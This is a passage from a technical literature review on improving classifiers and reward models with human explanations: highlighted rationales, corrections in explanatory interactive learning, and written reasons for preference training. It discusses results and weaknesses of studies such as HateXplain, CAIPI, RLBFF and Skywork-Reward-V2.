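Much of the recent work concerns hate speech, where a moderator may need to know why a system flagged a post. This work relies heavily on *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Annotators classified each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, named the community it targeted, and highlighted the words behind their decision.

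Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, used these highlights to train BERT's attention. BERT builds up its representation of a text in 12 layers. In each layer, 12 components called attention heads combine information from different words, and attention weights set how much each word contributes. The method, Supervised Rational Attention, takes one of these 144 heads and pushes its weights towards the highlighted words. It does so by adding a second term to the loss:

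alignment loss = (1/L) × [(a₁ − r₁)² + … + (a_L − r_L)²]

total loss = label loss + α × alignment loss

L is the number of words in the post. a₁ is the share of attention on the first word, and r₁ is 1 if at least half of the annotators who gave highlights marked that word and 0 otherwise. The second term applies only to offensive or hateful posts that have highlights. Its strength is set by α, which is 10 in the main experiment.

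In a post of 20 words with four highlighted, the alignment loss is 0.18 if the head spreads its attention evenly over the whole post, 0.15 if it attends to only one highlighted word, and 0.11 if it divides its attention equally among the four. The loss can't go below 0.11 because the attention shares must add up to 1, so the four highlighted words can't all reach their target of 1. Training therefore favours attention that covers all the highlighted words.

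The table compares the method with published results for plain BERT and for BERT-MRP, the most accurate competing method. It also includes Eilertsen and colleagues' own run with α set to zero, which uses the same code but no highlights.

| Measure | Plain BERT, published | BERT-MRP, published | Own run, no highlights | Supervised Rational Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.674 | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.682 |
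| Overlap with human highlights | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.019 | 0.539 |
| Fairness: posts that mention a group | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.717 | 0.714 |
| Fairness: false alarms | 0.709 | 0.748 | 0.717 | 0.718 |
| Fairness: missed attacks | 0.757 | 0.854 | 0.817 | 0.835 |
| Confidence lost without the top words | 0.447 | 0.479 | not reported | 0.417 |
| Confidence lost with only the top words | 0.057 | 0.067 | not reported | −0.013 |

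Overlap improved by far the most. This score counts a match when the words marked by both the model and the annotators make up more than half of the words marked by either. The new method scored 0.539, compared with 0.222 for the best earlier result, which came from an older type of network. In a separate experiment, overlap rose steadily with α, from 0.397 at α = 0.05 to 0.572 at α = 100.

Accuracy barely changed. Macro F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights each class equally, was 0.682 with highlights and 0.671 without. Repeated runs typically differed by about 0.010, so the gain is about the size of chance variation. Macro F1 also showed no steady trend as α increased. BERT-MRP learns to fill in missing parts of the human highlights before it learns to classify. It was more accurate but had an overlap of only 0.141, so highlights can evidently improve a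 model without making its explanations resemble them.

Highlights seem to affect fairness much less when the baseline is Eilertsen and colleagues' own BERT, run without highlights, rather than the published BERT. On the first fairness measure, how well a model separates harmful from harmless posts when both mention an identity group, the new method scored 0.714, which is less fair than the published 0.762 for plain BERT. Their own BERT scored 0.717, so most of the gap must come from other differences in the setup. The same is true of most of the improvement in catching attacks on identity groups, where the new method scored 0.835, compared with the published 0.757 and 0.817 for the run without highlights.

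The last two rows of the table measure faithfulness. If an explanation is faithful, removing the words with the most attention should greatly reduce the model's confidence, and keeping only those words should reduce it very little. Compared with published BERT, the method did slightly worse on the first test and better on the second. There is no matching run without highlights, so these differences could also come from the setup. The method supervises only one of 144 attention heads, and the others can still use other evidence. This may be why such a large change in the explanation had so little effect on the answers.

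One of the paper's examples is a post that compares admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. Annotators labelled it hate speech. When the model was trained without highlights, the head's attention was scattered over neutral words and the model gave "hate speech" a probability of 7%. When it was trained with highlights, attention moved to the metaphor and the probability rose to 39%. Both versions classified the post as offensive rather than hate speech.

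Eilertsen and colleagues found the same pattern in a Portuguese dataset of 7,000 comments. At the same strength of 10, overlap rose from 0 to 0.691 while macro F1 went from 0.903 to 0.906.

### Explanations for posts about different groups

Average overlap can hide differences between communities. The words that most influence a model's output might match people's highlights in posts about women but not in posts about refugees. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, measured this with the HateXplain data. They estimated each word's influence on the model's output and scored how highly the human-highlighted words ranked. They then averaged the scores for each of eight groups and took the gap between the best and worst averages.

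The Fair-REF method trains a classifier on labels and highlights together with an adversary, a second classifier trained to predict the targeted group from the first one's internal representation. The main classifier learns to make this prediction fail. In the paper's main results, Fair-REF had a smaller gap between groups than BERT (0.03 versus 0.08) and higher accuracy (76.3% versus 67.4%).

However, Fair-REF builds on RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained more extensively, so the comparison mixes the effect of the method with the effect of a stronger model. Another experiment in the paper uses RoBERTa throughout and adds the method's parts one at a time.

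| What RoBERTa learned from | Accuracy | Match with human highlights | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 74.8% | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| Labels and highlights | 75.6% | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| Labels and adversary | 75.9% | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| Labels, highlights and adversary | 76.3% | 0.59 | 0.030 |

Highlights accounted for most of the improvement in plausibility, but on their own they narrowed the gap by only 0.006. The adversary accounted for most of the reduction in the gap.

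Even that small effect is uncertain. RoBERTa trained on labels alone has an accuracy of 74.8% in this table but 69.2% in the paper's main comparison. Talukdar and colleagues also list a second result for labels and highlights without the adversary, with an accuracy of 78.4% and a gap of 0.061, slightly wider than the gap for labels alone. They used a single random seed, and trained the full method for up to 20 passes through the data but the main baselines for 10. Differences of several points between supposedly identical models make it hard to attribute a gain of 0.8 points to the highlights.

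### Results across tasks and models

The studies so far each developed a method and reported its best form. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) instead applied one simple form of attention supervision to four language models on 14 tasks, including judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and recognising whether a sentence mentions a person or a place. They trained the models with and without highlights and repeated each run three times.

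Training with highlights improved average performance in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task. Only 10 of those improvements remained after the researchers accounted for variation between runs. Five of the 10 were with BERT, and none were with GPT-Neo. Highlights therefore don't reliably help, and a gain with one model is little evidence that another model will improve.

One result does fit the prediction that reasons help most when conditions change. In one task, models had to recognise whether a sentence makes an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. A model can do well on familiar topics by learning their vocabulary, but this shortcut fails on new ones. Highlights improved BERT's F1 score by 1% on the topics it had trained on and by 14% on new topics. None of the other three models improved on new topics, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

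Kamp and colleagues also tested whether developers could predict which highlights would help. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, a model's existing ability to infer the label from the highlights alone was a poor guide. In hate speech detection, training on every word any annotator had marked mostly worked better than training only on the words all of them had marked. This agrees with Carton and colleagues' finding that omissions do more harm than extra words.

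### Highlights or more labels

Even when highlights improve a model, labelling more examples might improve it more for the same effort. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, tested this on cancer pathology reports. The task was to identify which of 69 sites in the body a cancer had started in. The researchers had 87,252 labelled training reports and 96,679 highlights from specialists. They added each highlight to the training data as a separate short example, because supervising attention had worked less well in preliminary tests. For comparison, they added 96,679 more labelled reports instead of the highlights.

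| Training data | Accuracy, standard model | Accuracy, model with extra attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| Reports and highlights | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Reports and more reports | 90.3% | 90.8% |

Extra reports helped both models more than highlights did. Metzner and colleagues matched the number of items but did not measure annotators' time. In the 2007 timings, though, highlighting a text took most annotators about as long as labelling another one, so the comparison is probably roughly fair. Extra reports also made the model's attention overlap more with the specialists' highlights, in one of the two attention mechanisms by about as much as training on the highlights did.

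The highlights may have added little because the same information appears elsewhere in the reports. On average, a highlight covered about 4% of a report. When the researchers removed the highlighted words and trained the standard model on the remaining text, accuracy fell only from 88.5% to 88.1%, so the model could find the cancer site from other parts of the report.

Metzner and colleagues recommend that annotators label more documents if accuracy is the goal. This advice applies most clearly to large datasets. In what the researchers call a low-resource test, they added between 100 and 1,000 highlights for each of ten common cancers, and overall performance generally fell. But all 87,252 labelled reports remained in the training data, so only the highlights were scarce. The theory predicts that highlights help most when a hospital has only a few hundred labelled reports and a specialist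 can highlight all of them.

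## Correcting a model's explanations during training

People can correct the evidence behind a model's predictions after it makes them, rather than highlighting evidence in advance. Researchers call this explanatory interactive learning. In experiments where researchers planted a shortcut that worked in the training data but failed in the test data, corrections have raised accuracy by 30 percentage points or more. But in nearly all of these experiments, the corrections came from software and contained no mistakes. Few studies have retrained a model on real people's corrections and measured the result.

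### One round of correction

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, set out the procedure and built a version of it called CAIPI. Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks an unlabelled case, usually one that the model is unsure about.
2. The model predicts a label.
3. An explanation method shows which features contributed most to the prediction.
4. The person corrects the label, the evidence or neither.
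5. The program adds the case and any correction to the training data and retrains the model.

CAIPI uses a method called LIME for the third step. LIME makes many altered versions of the case, for example by leaving out words, and fits a simple model to how the prediction changes.

A round can end in three ways. If the model labels a strong CV "good fit" because of the PhD and the publications, it is right for the right reasons, and the person has nothing to correct. If it labels the same CV "poor fit", the person supplies the right label. CAIPI treats the evidence as wrong too, but doesn't have the person correct it. If the model labels the CV "good fit" because of the university email address, it is right for the wrong reasons. The prediction alone wouldn't reveal this, but the person also sees the evidence and marks the address as irrelevant.

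Teso and Kersting tested whether people notice the difference. They told 17 students that a model was learning to recognise small black-and-white images whose two top corners are white. The students watched three training sessions that had the same images, predictions and labels and differed only in the evidence displayed. In each session, the model was wrong three times and then right twice.

| Evidence on display | Students who believed the model classified correctly | Students who believed it had learned the right rule |
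|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Settles on the two top corners | 76% | 65% |
| Never settles on the two top corners | 29% | 12% |

Bad evidence made students doubt a model whose predictions had not changed. The effect of good evidence is less certain, because 35% and 65% represent only 6 and 11 students. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) ran a redesigned version of the study with 106 people. Those who saw evidence for a wrong rule trusted the model less than the other groups. Overall trust did not differ significantly between people who saw correct evidence and people who saw none. Participants did not correct the model's explanations in either study.

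### Two ways to use a correction

CAIPI turns each correction into counterexamples, which are copies of the case with the irrelevant part changed and the label kept. For the CV, it could add three copies with other email addresses, all labelled "good fit". If the person marks four features and the program makes three copies for each, the training data grow by 12 examples. The new values can be random or can come from other training cases with the same label, but the second option would fail here because every approved CV lists a university address.

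Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the loss instead:

penalty = sum over all cases and features of [A × ∂(ln p₁ + … + ln p_K)/∂x]²

total loss = label loss + λ₁ × penalty + λ₂ × sum of squared weights

A is 1 if the person marked feature x as irrelevant in that case and 0 otherwise. p₁ to p_K are the model's probabilities for the K possible labels. The derivative is the input gradient, which measures how quickly the model's output changes as the feature changes. Training therefore favours models whose output barely responds to the marked features.

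Suppose the model computes a score, a × PhD + b × university email, and gives "good fit" a probability p of 1/(1 + e^−score). Both features are 1 for this CV, so the gradient for the email address is b × (1 − 2p). If a is 0 and b is 2, p is 0.88 and the gradient is −1.52. Its square is 2.32, which adds 0.23 to the loss when λ₁ is 0.1. The table compares this model with two others and leaves out the last term of the loss, which is tiny.

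| Model | a (PhD) | b (email) | Loss on the CV | Loss on a copy with a private address | Penalty × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD only | 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Both equally | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Email only | 0 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.23 |

The label alone leaves the three models tied. Either method breaks the tie in favour of the PhD.

Counterexamples work with any kind of model, but they need extra storage and sensible replacement values. The penalty needs neither, but it works only for models with gradients. It also discourages the use of a feature without forbidding it. Ross and colleagues prefer this because people's marks may be imprecise. A strong penalty can still suppress real causes, as the theory of partial knowledge predicts.

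Developers can't choose λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-out data, because those data usually contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty term is about as large as the label loss. In their tests, a value ten times too high or too low made little difference, but a much higher one left the model no more accurate than random guessing. Teso and colleagues report that a comparison of several later methods found none that was best on every test.

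### Shortcuts that researchers planted

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on pictures of handwritten digits, adding a small grey patch to a corner of each. The patch's shade corresponded to the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The network reached 96% accuracy on the original pictures but 55% on the ones with patches. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, accuracy returned to the original level.

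Teso and Kersting did the same with pictures of clothing. Accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per training picture, and 85% with three or five. The gradient penalty also reached 85%. These gains are much larger than those from highlights on ordinary test sets, as the theory predicts for tests that break a misleading correlation. However, every training picture needed a correction, which would be a huge amount of work for a person.

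Correcting a small share of the training data can be enough to change which rule a network learns. Ross and colleagues built a set of small coloured images in which two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row, always gave the same label. Without corrections, the network always learned the corner rule. To switch it to the other rule, they needed to mark the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included marked images, 50 marked images were enough.

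In tests on the same images, marking every pixel except the corners as irrelevant let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 labeled images, compared with almost 10,000 without corrections. But marking only the corners as irrelevant, to force the network to use the rule it found harder, reduced accuracy until there were enough images to learn that rule.

Ross and colleagues also found a method that doesn't require people to mark pictures. They trained a network, then trained another with a penalty for relying on the same features, and repeated this to get a series of networks that use different evidence. On the digits, the second network already matched the original accuracy. A person still has to decide which network has the right reasons, but that takes much less work than marking pictures.

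### Diseased leaves

Schramowski and colleagues studied a shortcut that no one had deliberately introduced. They used a hyperspectral camera, which records many wavelengths at each point, including some that people can't see. They had 2,410 images of discs cut from sugar beet leaves and laid on agar, a nutrient gel. Some leaves were healthy and others were infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. A neural network distinguished healthy from infected leaves with 99% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the two groups.

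Heat maps of the network's evidence showed that it often recognised infected samples by the gel around the leaf. After reviewing the predictions and heat maps, a plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers therefore marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant in every image and retrained the network with a version of the gradient penalty. The retrained network used only the leaf, and for infected samples it often focused on the spots.

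There were no test images without the misleading gel, so the researchers replaced the background in the existing ones with a uniform value.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background set to the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background set to the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network scored four points lower than the uncorrected one on the original images, where the shortcut still worked. With the second replacement background, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing and the corrected one lost 13 points. Part of this difference may come from the artificial backgrounds, which neither network had seen in training. Photographs of leaves on a different gel would have been a better test.

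The correction failed on ordinary colour images made from the same data. Schramowski and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000, and none stopped the network from using the background. They think the leaf tissue shows too little of the disease in visible colours. For a correction to work, the remaining evidence has to be good enough to replace the evidence the model should ignore.

### When a marked region is too coarse

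In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify photographs as showing a man or a woman, using counterexamples, the gradient penalty and combinations of the two. They used outlines of the person in each photograph in place of user feedback, so the corrections marked everything outside the outline as irrelevant.

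The uncorrected network was 74.6% accurate. Only 2 of 22 corrected versions did better, and the best reached 75.4%, a difference of no more than about two test images. The version whose evidence best matched the outlines scored 66.1%. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so background shortcuts probably still worked, and the results don't show how the networks would do on photographs from other collections. The outlines also include clothing, so these corrections couldn't stop the network from relying on stereotypes about dress.

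A highlighted region shows where a model finds its evidence, but not which feature of that region it uses. If a heat map highlights a red sports car, as in an example from Teso and colleagues, the model may depend on the colour, the type of car, or the presence of any car. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by asking a person about whole pictures. Suppose a classifier has learned that men are never blond. An image generator changes a photograph of a blond woman until the classifier labels it "not blond", and the result may be a blond man. A person sees that the hair is still blond, and the new picture is added to the training data with the label "blond".

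This takes no technical skill, but Bender and colleagues consider human judges impractical for experiments that need thousands of judgements. As a substitute, they offer a second model trained on data without the shortcut. Developers who had such data could train their own model on it directly, so results with this substitute mainly show what a perfect judge could achieve.

### When the model questions the label

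Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia (2025), in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making*, reverse the roles. In their system, FRANK, a person labels records one at a time while a decision tree learns from the labels. If a new label conflicts with what the tree has learned from earlier ones, FRANK may challenge it. Whether it does depends on this score:

scepticism = c(model's label) × r(model) − c(person's label) × r(person)

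Here c is the tree's confidence in a label, and r is the track record of the tree or the person, the share of past occasions on which their choice of that label became the final decision. Suppose the tree gives "promote" a confidence of 0.8 and the person chooses "don't promote". If the track records are 0.9 for the tree and 0.7 for the person, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.58. FRANK challenges the person when the score is above a threshold, which was 0.05 in the experiments. The person can ask for an explanation and can refuse to change the label. The tree's track record starts at 0 and the person's at 1, so FRANK doesn't challenge the person at first.

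In FRANK, a supervisor can also set rules that override the person. If two records differ only in a protected attribute such as sex, the person must give both the same label, by changing either the new label or the old one. FRANK also regularly suggests changes to past labels that would make outcomes more equal between the two groups defined by that attribute.

Mazzoni and colleagues tested FRANK with simulated users on 2,000 records per dataset. The table shows the accuracy of the final labels for users who accepted or refused challenges at random.

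| Simulated user | Alone | Promotions, challenges only | Promotions, all checks | Reoffending, challenges only | Reoffending, fairness checks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 95% | 91% | 80% | 66% |
| Right 75% of the time | 75% | 82% | 86% | 65% | 58% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 70% | 82% | 50% | 54% |

Challenges helped when the model was more accurate than the user. In these runs the model was right about 93% of the time on promotions, but only 48% to 64% of the time on reoffending. High accuracy is easier to reach on the promotion task because only 8% of the employees were promoted, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right 92% of the time. The fairness checks often lowered accuracy, but Mazzoni and colleagues point out that agreement with a biased dataset doesn't make a decision right.

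Explanations made one type of simulated user more compliant. On the reoffending data, this user accepted 94% of challenges after checking FRANK's examples, compared with about half when choosing at random. The accuracy of the final labels fell from 60% to 53%.

### Corrections from real people

Simulated users mark every irrelevant feature and never mark a relevant one. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, measured how close real people come to this. They showed 713 people blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly marked the evidence a model had used to detect the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face.

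In the first of two experiments, 60% of the boxes were initially exactly right, 20% covered a quarter of the face and 20% missed it, so the boxes covered 65% of the face on average. People's corrections raised this to about 76%. They improved the average coverage of the wrong boxes from 12.5% to 69%, but they also moved some boxes that were already right, which lowered the average for the initially correct boxes from 100% to 80%. On the hardest photographs, that average fell to 67%. Experts with more time would probably do better, but a model trained on real corrections would still receive some that make its evidence worse.

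Pesenti and colleagues had no real model to retrain. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which participants believed that a text classifier was learning from their feedback, but the researchers only simulated the updates. Simulating updates makes sense in a study of how giving feedback affects trust, but it can't show whether the feedback improves a model.

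Some experiments use people's real corrections to change a system. An early example is EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows users the words behind its decisions and lets them change how much each word counts. Teso and colleagues report that this helped people adapt the sorter to their needs more quickly. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system joint physical activities by demonstrating and describing them. The system then demonstrated what it had learned, and the users corrected it. Most had time for only one round of corrections. The system's programs became 16.7% more complete on average. They also became 6.9% more correct, but that gain was not statistically significant. The study compared the programs before and after correction, so it doesn't show whether a second demonstration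 would have helped as much.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) comes closest to testing explanatory interactive learning with real users. Its image classifiers first score a picture for understandable concepts, such as "beach" or "grass", and then predict a label from those scores. A user looks through the concepts once and removes the irrelevant ones. This is much less work than correcting individual pictures, but it may not be enough, because the remaining concepts can carry the same information as the removed ones.

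The program therefore retrains the classifier on pictures weighted to make background and species unrelated. Suppose 90 of 100 waterbirds appear on water and 90 of 100 landbirds appear on land. Each waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.56 and each waterbird on land gets a weight of 5, so each group counts as about 50 pictures. The program also pastes other backgrounds into the typical pictures.

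Enouen and Galhotra tested the method with two kinds of classifier on several datasets that all had known shortcuts. The feedback came from real users and from a language model. Accuracy on the group that the classifier handled worst, such as waterbirds on land, rose by up to 26% over the original model. The language model's feedback also worked well, so the improvement may not require a person to choose the concepts.

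## Training language models on written reasons

Highlights and corrections point to evidence already in the input. A written reason can also name the standard a person judged by, such as accuracy or brevity. This could help in training chatbots, because developers often train them on people's preferences between whole responses, and those preferences don't show which standard people used. Written reasons have improved the models that judge chatbot responses and greatly improved arithmetic in small language models, but they have lowered accuracy on many simpler tasks. In much of this research a language model wrote the reasons, so the results are only indirect evidence about the value of human reasons.

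### What a preference label leaves out

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes preference labels that NVIDIA collected for 40,476 pairs of responses. Annotators read a conversation and two possible responses, then either rejected both or compared them on a six-point scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better. They justified each choice in a sentence or two. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three verdicts that agreed most.

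Developers train the standard reward model on the verdicts without the justifications. The model scores each response separately. As in the robot example, the Bradley–Terry formula, 1/(1 + e^−d), converts the difference d between two scores into the probability that people prefer one response to the other. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, d is 0.8 and the predicted probability that people prefer A is 0.69. If people did prefer A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. Widening the difference to 2 would cut the loss to 0.13, so training pushes the scores apart. Developers then use the reward model in reinforcement learning, in which a chatbot writes several responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

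The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to both would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of −14.5 can't be interpreted on its own. The formula also doesn't include the reason for the difference. A might lead by 0.8 because it is more accurate, more polite or longer.

Response length does affect these models. Wang and colleagues tested two of them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct responses with incorrect ones. A model trained on the English labels chose the correct response 84.6% of the time when both were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect one was longer. For a model trained on the multilingual labels, the figure fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. The researchers trained both models in the same way, so the difference evidently came from the labels, although no label mentioned length.

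A label can also reflect standards that a later user doesn't share. Under the guidelines, annotators of computer code had to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, where only correctness counts and guessing would score about 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mismatch in standards caused the low score.

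### From comments to principles

NVIDIA's annotators also wrote longer comments on individual responses, and *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses these comments as training data. They come from a dataset of 40,821 samples, each with a prompt, two responses and up to three comments per response. More than 7,000 people wrote the comments, which are 50 to 250 words long. The method, Binary Flexible Feedback, extracts principles from the comments. A principle is a standard that a response either meets or fails, such as being clear or including explanatory comments in code.

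The extraction has four steps:

1. A language model, DeepSeek V3, reads a comment and lists its principles. For each one, it quotes the supporting words and records whether the response meets the principle: yes, no or partly.
2. A program compares the quotation with the comment and discards the principle if the two don't match closely enough. This removes 2.2% of the principles and guards against inventions by the language model.
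3. The program discards every principle marked "partly". It also discards "helpfulness", because all the comments open with a general rating of how helpful the response is.
4. The program keeps a principle only if each of the other annotators raised a similar one. "Accuracy" and "correctness" count as similar.

The last step removed by far the most principles. The process reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 if a principle that three annotators share counts once. Wang and colleagues also tried a looser test of similarity, which left 95,000 distinct principles, and a stricter one, which left 11,000. Both produced less accurate reward models, even though the looser test kept nearly three times as many principles. However, the filter also discards a real flaw if only one careful annotator noticed it.

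Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted principles against the original comments, and the majority agreed with the extraction in 112 cases (88.9%). But the volunteers often disagreed with each other. Their agreement score was 0.447, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They checked only whether each principle matched the comment, not whether the comment was right about the response.

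### Where the gain comes from

The new reward model takes a conversation, a response and a principle as input, and predicts "yes" or "no" for whether the response meets the principle. Its score is ln P(yes) − ln P(no). If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for one response and 0.6 for another, the scores are 2.2 and 0.4. Even without another response for comparison, a positive score means that the model rates the response as more likely than not to meet the principle.

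Wang and colleagues compared the model trained on principles with a Bradley–Terry model trained on preference labels for the same prompts and responses. On RM-Bench, the model trained on principles scored 83.6% and the Bradley–Terry model 78.5%. Most of the gain came from the hard pairs, where the incorrect response is longer or more neatly formatted. Accuracy on these was 80.5% with principles and 64.2% without. The difference was smaller where neither response has the better style, at 84.9% compared with 82.0%. On the easy pairs, where the correct response has the better style, the model trained on principles did slightly worse, at 85.5% compared with 89.2%. This fits the theoretical prediction that reasons help most when a misleading correlation does not hold in the test.

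However, the comparison gives one model extra help, because the researchers supplied it during the test with a principle suited to each category of question and gave the Bradley–Terry model none. Two further versions help to separate the effects.

| What the model learned from | Standard in the test | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | None stated | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes-or-no labels for helpfulness | Helpfulness | 79.9% | 71.4% |
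| Many principles | Accuracy of information | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Many principles | A principle chosen for each category | 83.6% | 76.3% |

When the test used a single standard throughout, a model trained on many principles scored 2 points higher on RM-Bench than one trained on helpfulness alone, and no higher on JudgeBench. Most of the gain on JudgeBench appeared only when someone told the model what to judge by. This is useful for developers who know what they want, but the gain comes from stating the standard when the model is used as well as from training on reasons.

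The baseline was also weaker than it could have been. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Bradley–Terry models trained on parts of the label set beat the model trained on all of it. The model trained on the multilingual labels scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, and the one trained on the English labels scored 73.7% on JudgeBench. The principles beat these scores by only 1.2 and 2.6 points.

PrincipleBench is a set of 487 comparisons that tests qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition. The model trained on principles scored 91.6% on it and the Bradley–Terry model scored 89.5%, a difference of about ten comparisons.

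A slower version writes out its reasoning before it answers. It scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, the top score on the public JudgeBench leaderboard on September 24, 2025. But it scored 83.8% on PrincipleBench, lower than all the faster models. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason give too much weight to correctness, because their training tasks measure little else.

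The researchers then used the slower version to train a chatbot, Qwen3-32B. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the Bradley–Terry model. This comparison does not separate the effect of the principles from the effect of written reasoning, which takes over 100 times as long per judgement.

### More labels instead of reasons

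A model trained on labels alone had already beaten these scores on RM-Bench. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (July 2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on 26 million preference pairs, over 600 times as many as in NVIDIA's dataset. Their main model has 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 70 billion for NVIDIA's fast model, and scored 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench. An experimental version scored 96.0% and 83.4%, ahead of Binary Flexible Feedback on both.

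Written reasons can still improve a model indirectly, by helping annotators give the right label. Liu and colleagues had a language model write annotators a short guide to each pair of responses, covering the type of task, the qualities a user would want and how to judge them. In one experiment, the starting reward model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. Adding pairs that annotators had checked without the guide raised the average to 71.4, and adding pairs checked with the guide raised it to 72.1. When annotators could also use search engines and AI tools, the average reached 74.2.

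The quality of the labels mattered as much as their number. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, while about 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model.

Later systems have combined stated standards with stronger language models. *Skill-RM* (2026) gives a language model a reusable set of instructions and resources for judging responses. In June 2026 it scored 91.5% on RM-Bench and 82.1% on JudgeBench. A larger version scored higher on JudgeBench (85.2%) but lower on RM-Bench (84.2%).

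A higher benchmark score also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be more useful for training. NVIDIA's multilingual reward model beat its English one on RM-Bench, 82.4% to 79.9%. But when the researchers trained the same chatbot with each, the chatbot's score on an earlier version of Arena Hard rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English model and only to 69.8 with the multilingual one.

### Reasons that a model writes for itself

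Developers can also skip the reward model. In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the chatbot learns from each pair directly. Training makes it more likely to write the preferred response and less likely to write the rejected one. Just and colleagues, whose information analysis treats reasons as a source of extra bits, added a second task. The chatbot must also learn to write the reason, given the prompt, the two responses and the verdict:

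loss = −ln P(preferred response wins) − γ × ln P(reason, given the verdict)

The first part of the loss uses the Bradley–Terry formula. A response's score is β × ln(its probability now / its probability before training). Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The scores then differ by 0.14, the preferred response wins with probability 0.53, and this part is 0.63. The second part falls as the model gets better at predicting the words of the reason, and γ sets its weight.

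In their main experiments, Just and colleagues had a language model write the reasons, not people. They showed Mistral-7B, the model they were about to train, each pair of responses and which one was preferred, and it explained the choice. In UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets, the preferences also came from a model, GPT-4. The experiments therefore test whether explanations are useful as training text, but don't measure what people can add.

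GPT-4o judged the models by comparing their responses. On the other dataset, Orca, ordinary DPO needed 9,000 pairs to beat the starting model in about 60% of comparisons. Training with reasons reached that rate with 3,000 pairs and exceeded 66% with more data. The claim that reasons can reduce the data needed by up to a factor of three is based on this result. In direct comparisons on both datasets, the model trained with reasons beat the DPO model more than 60% of the time.

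Part of the gain may come from correcting the baseline's excessive length. On Orca, the ordinary DPO model wrote responses more than five times as long as the model trained with reasons did, even though the preferred responses in that dataset were shorter on average than the rejected ones. Reasons that mention conciseness may have prevented this. The effect on factual accuracy was much smaller. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, reasons raised accuracy from 34.9% to 35.7% after training on Orca and from 31.5% to 33.1% after training on UltraFeedback.

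Models learned faster from general reasons, such as "clearer and more concise", than from detailed ones about the particular responses. Just and colleagues suggest that general reasons recur across examples, so the model can apply them more easily. But when the researchers shuffled the detailed reasons so that none matched its pair of responses, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the original reasons.

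These experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters and at most 12,000 pairs. A reason that a model invents also can't reveal an annotator's private standard. If an annotator preferred a response because it matched their company's policy, for example, but neither the prompt nor the responses mention that policy, the model can only guess.

### Tasks on which reasons lower accuracy

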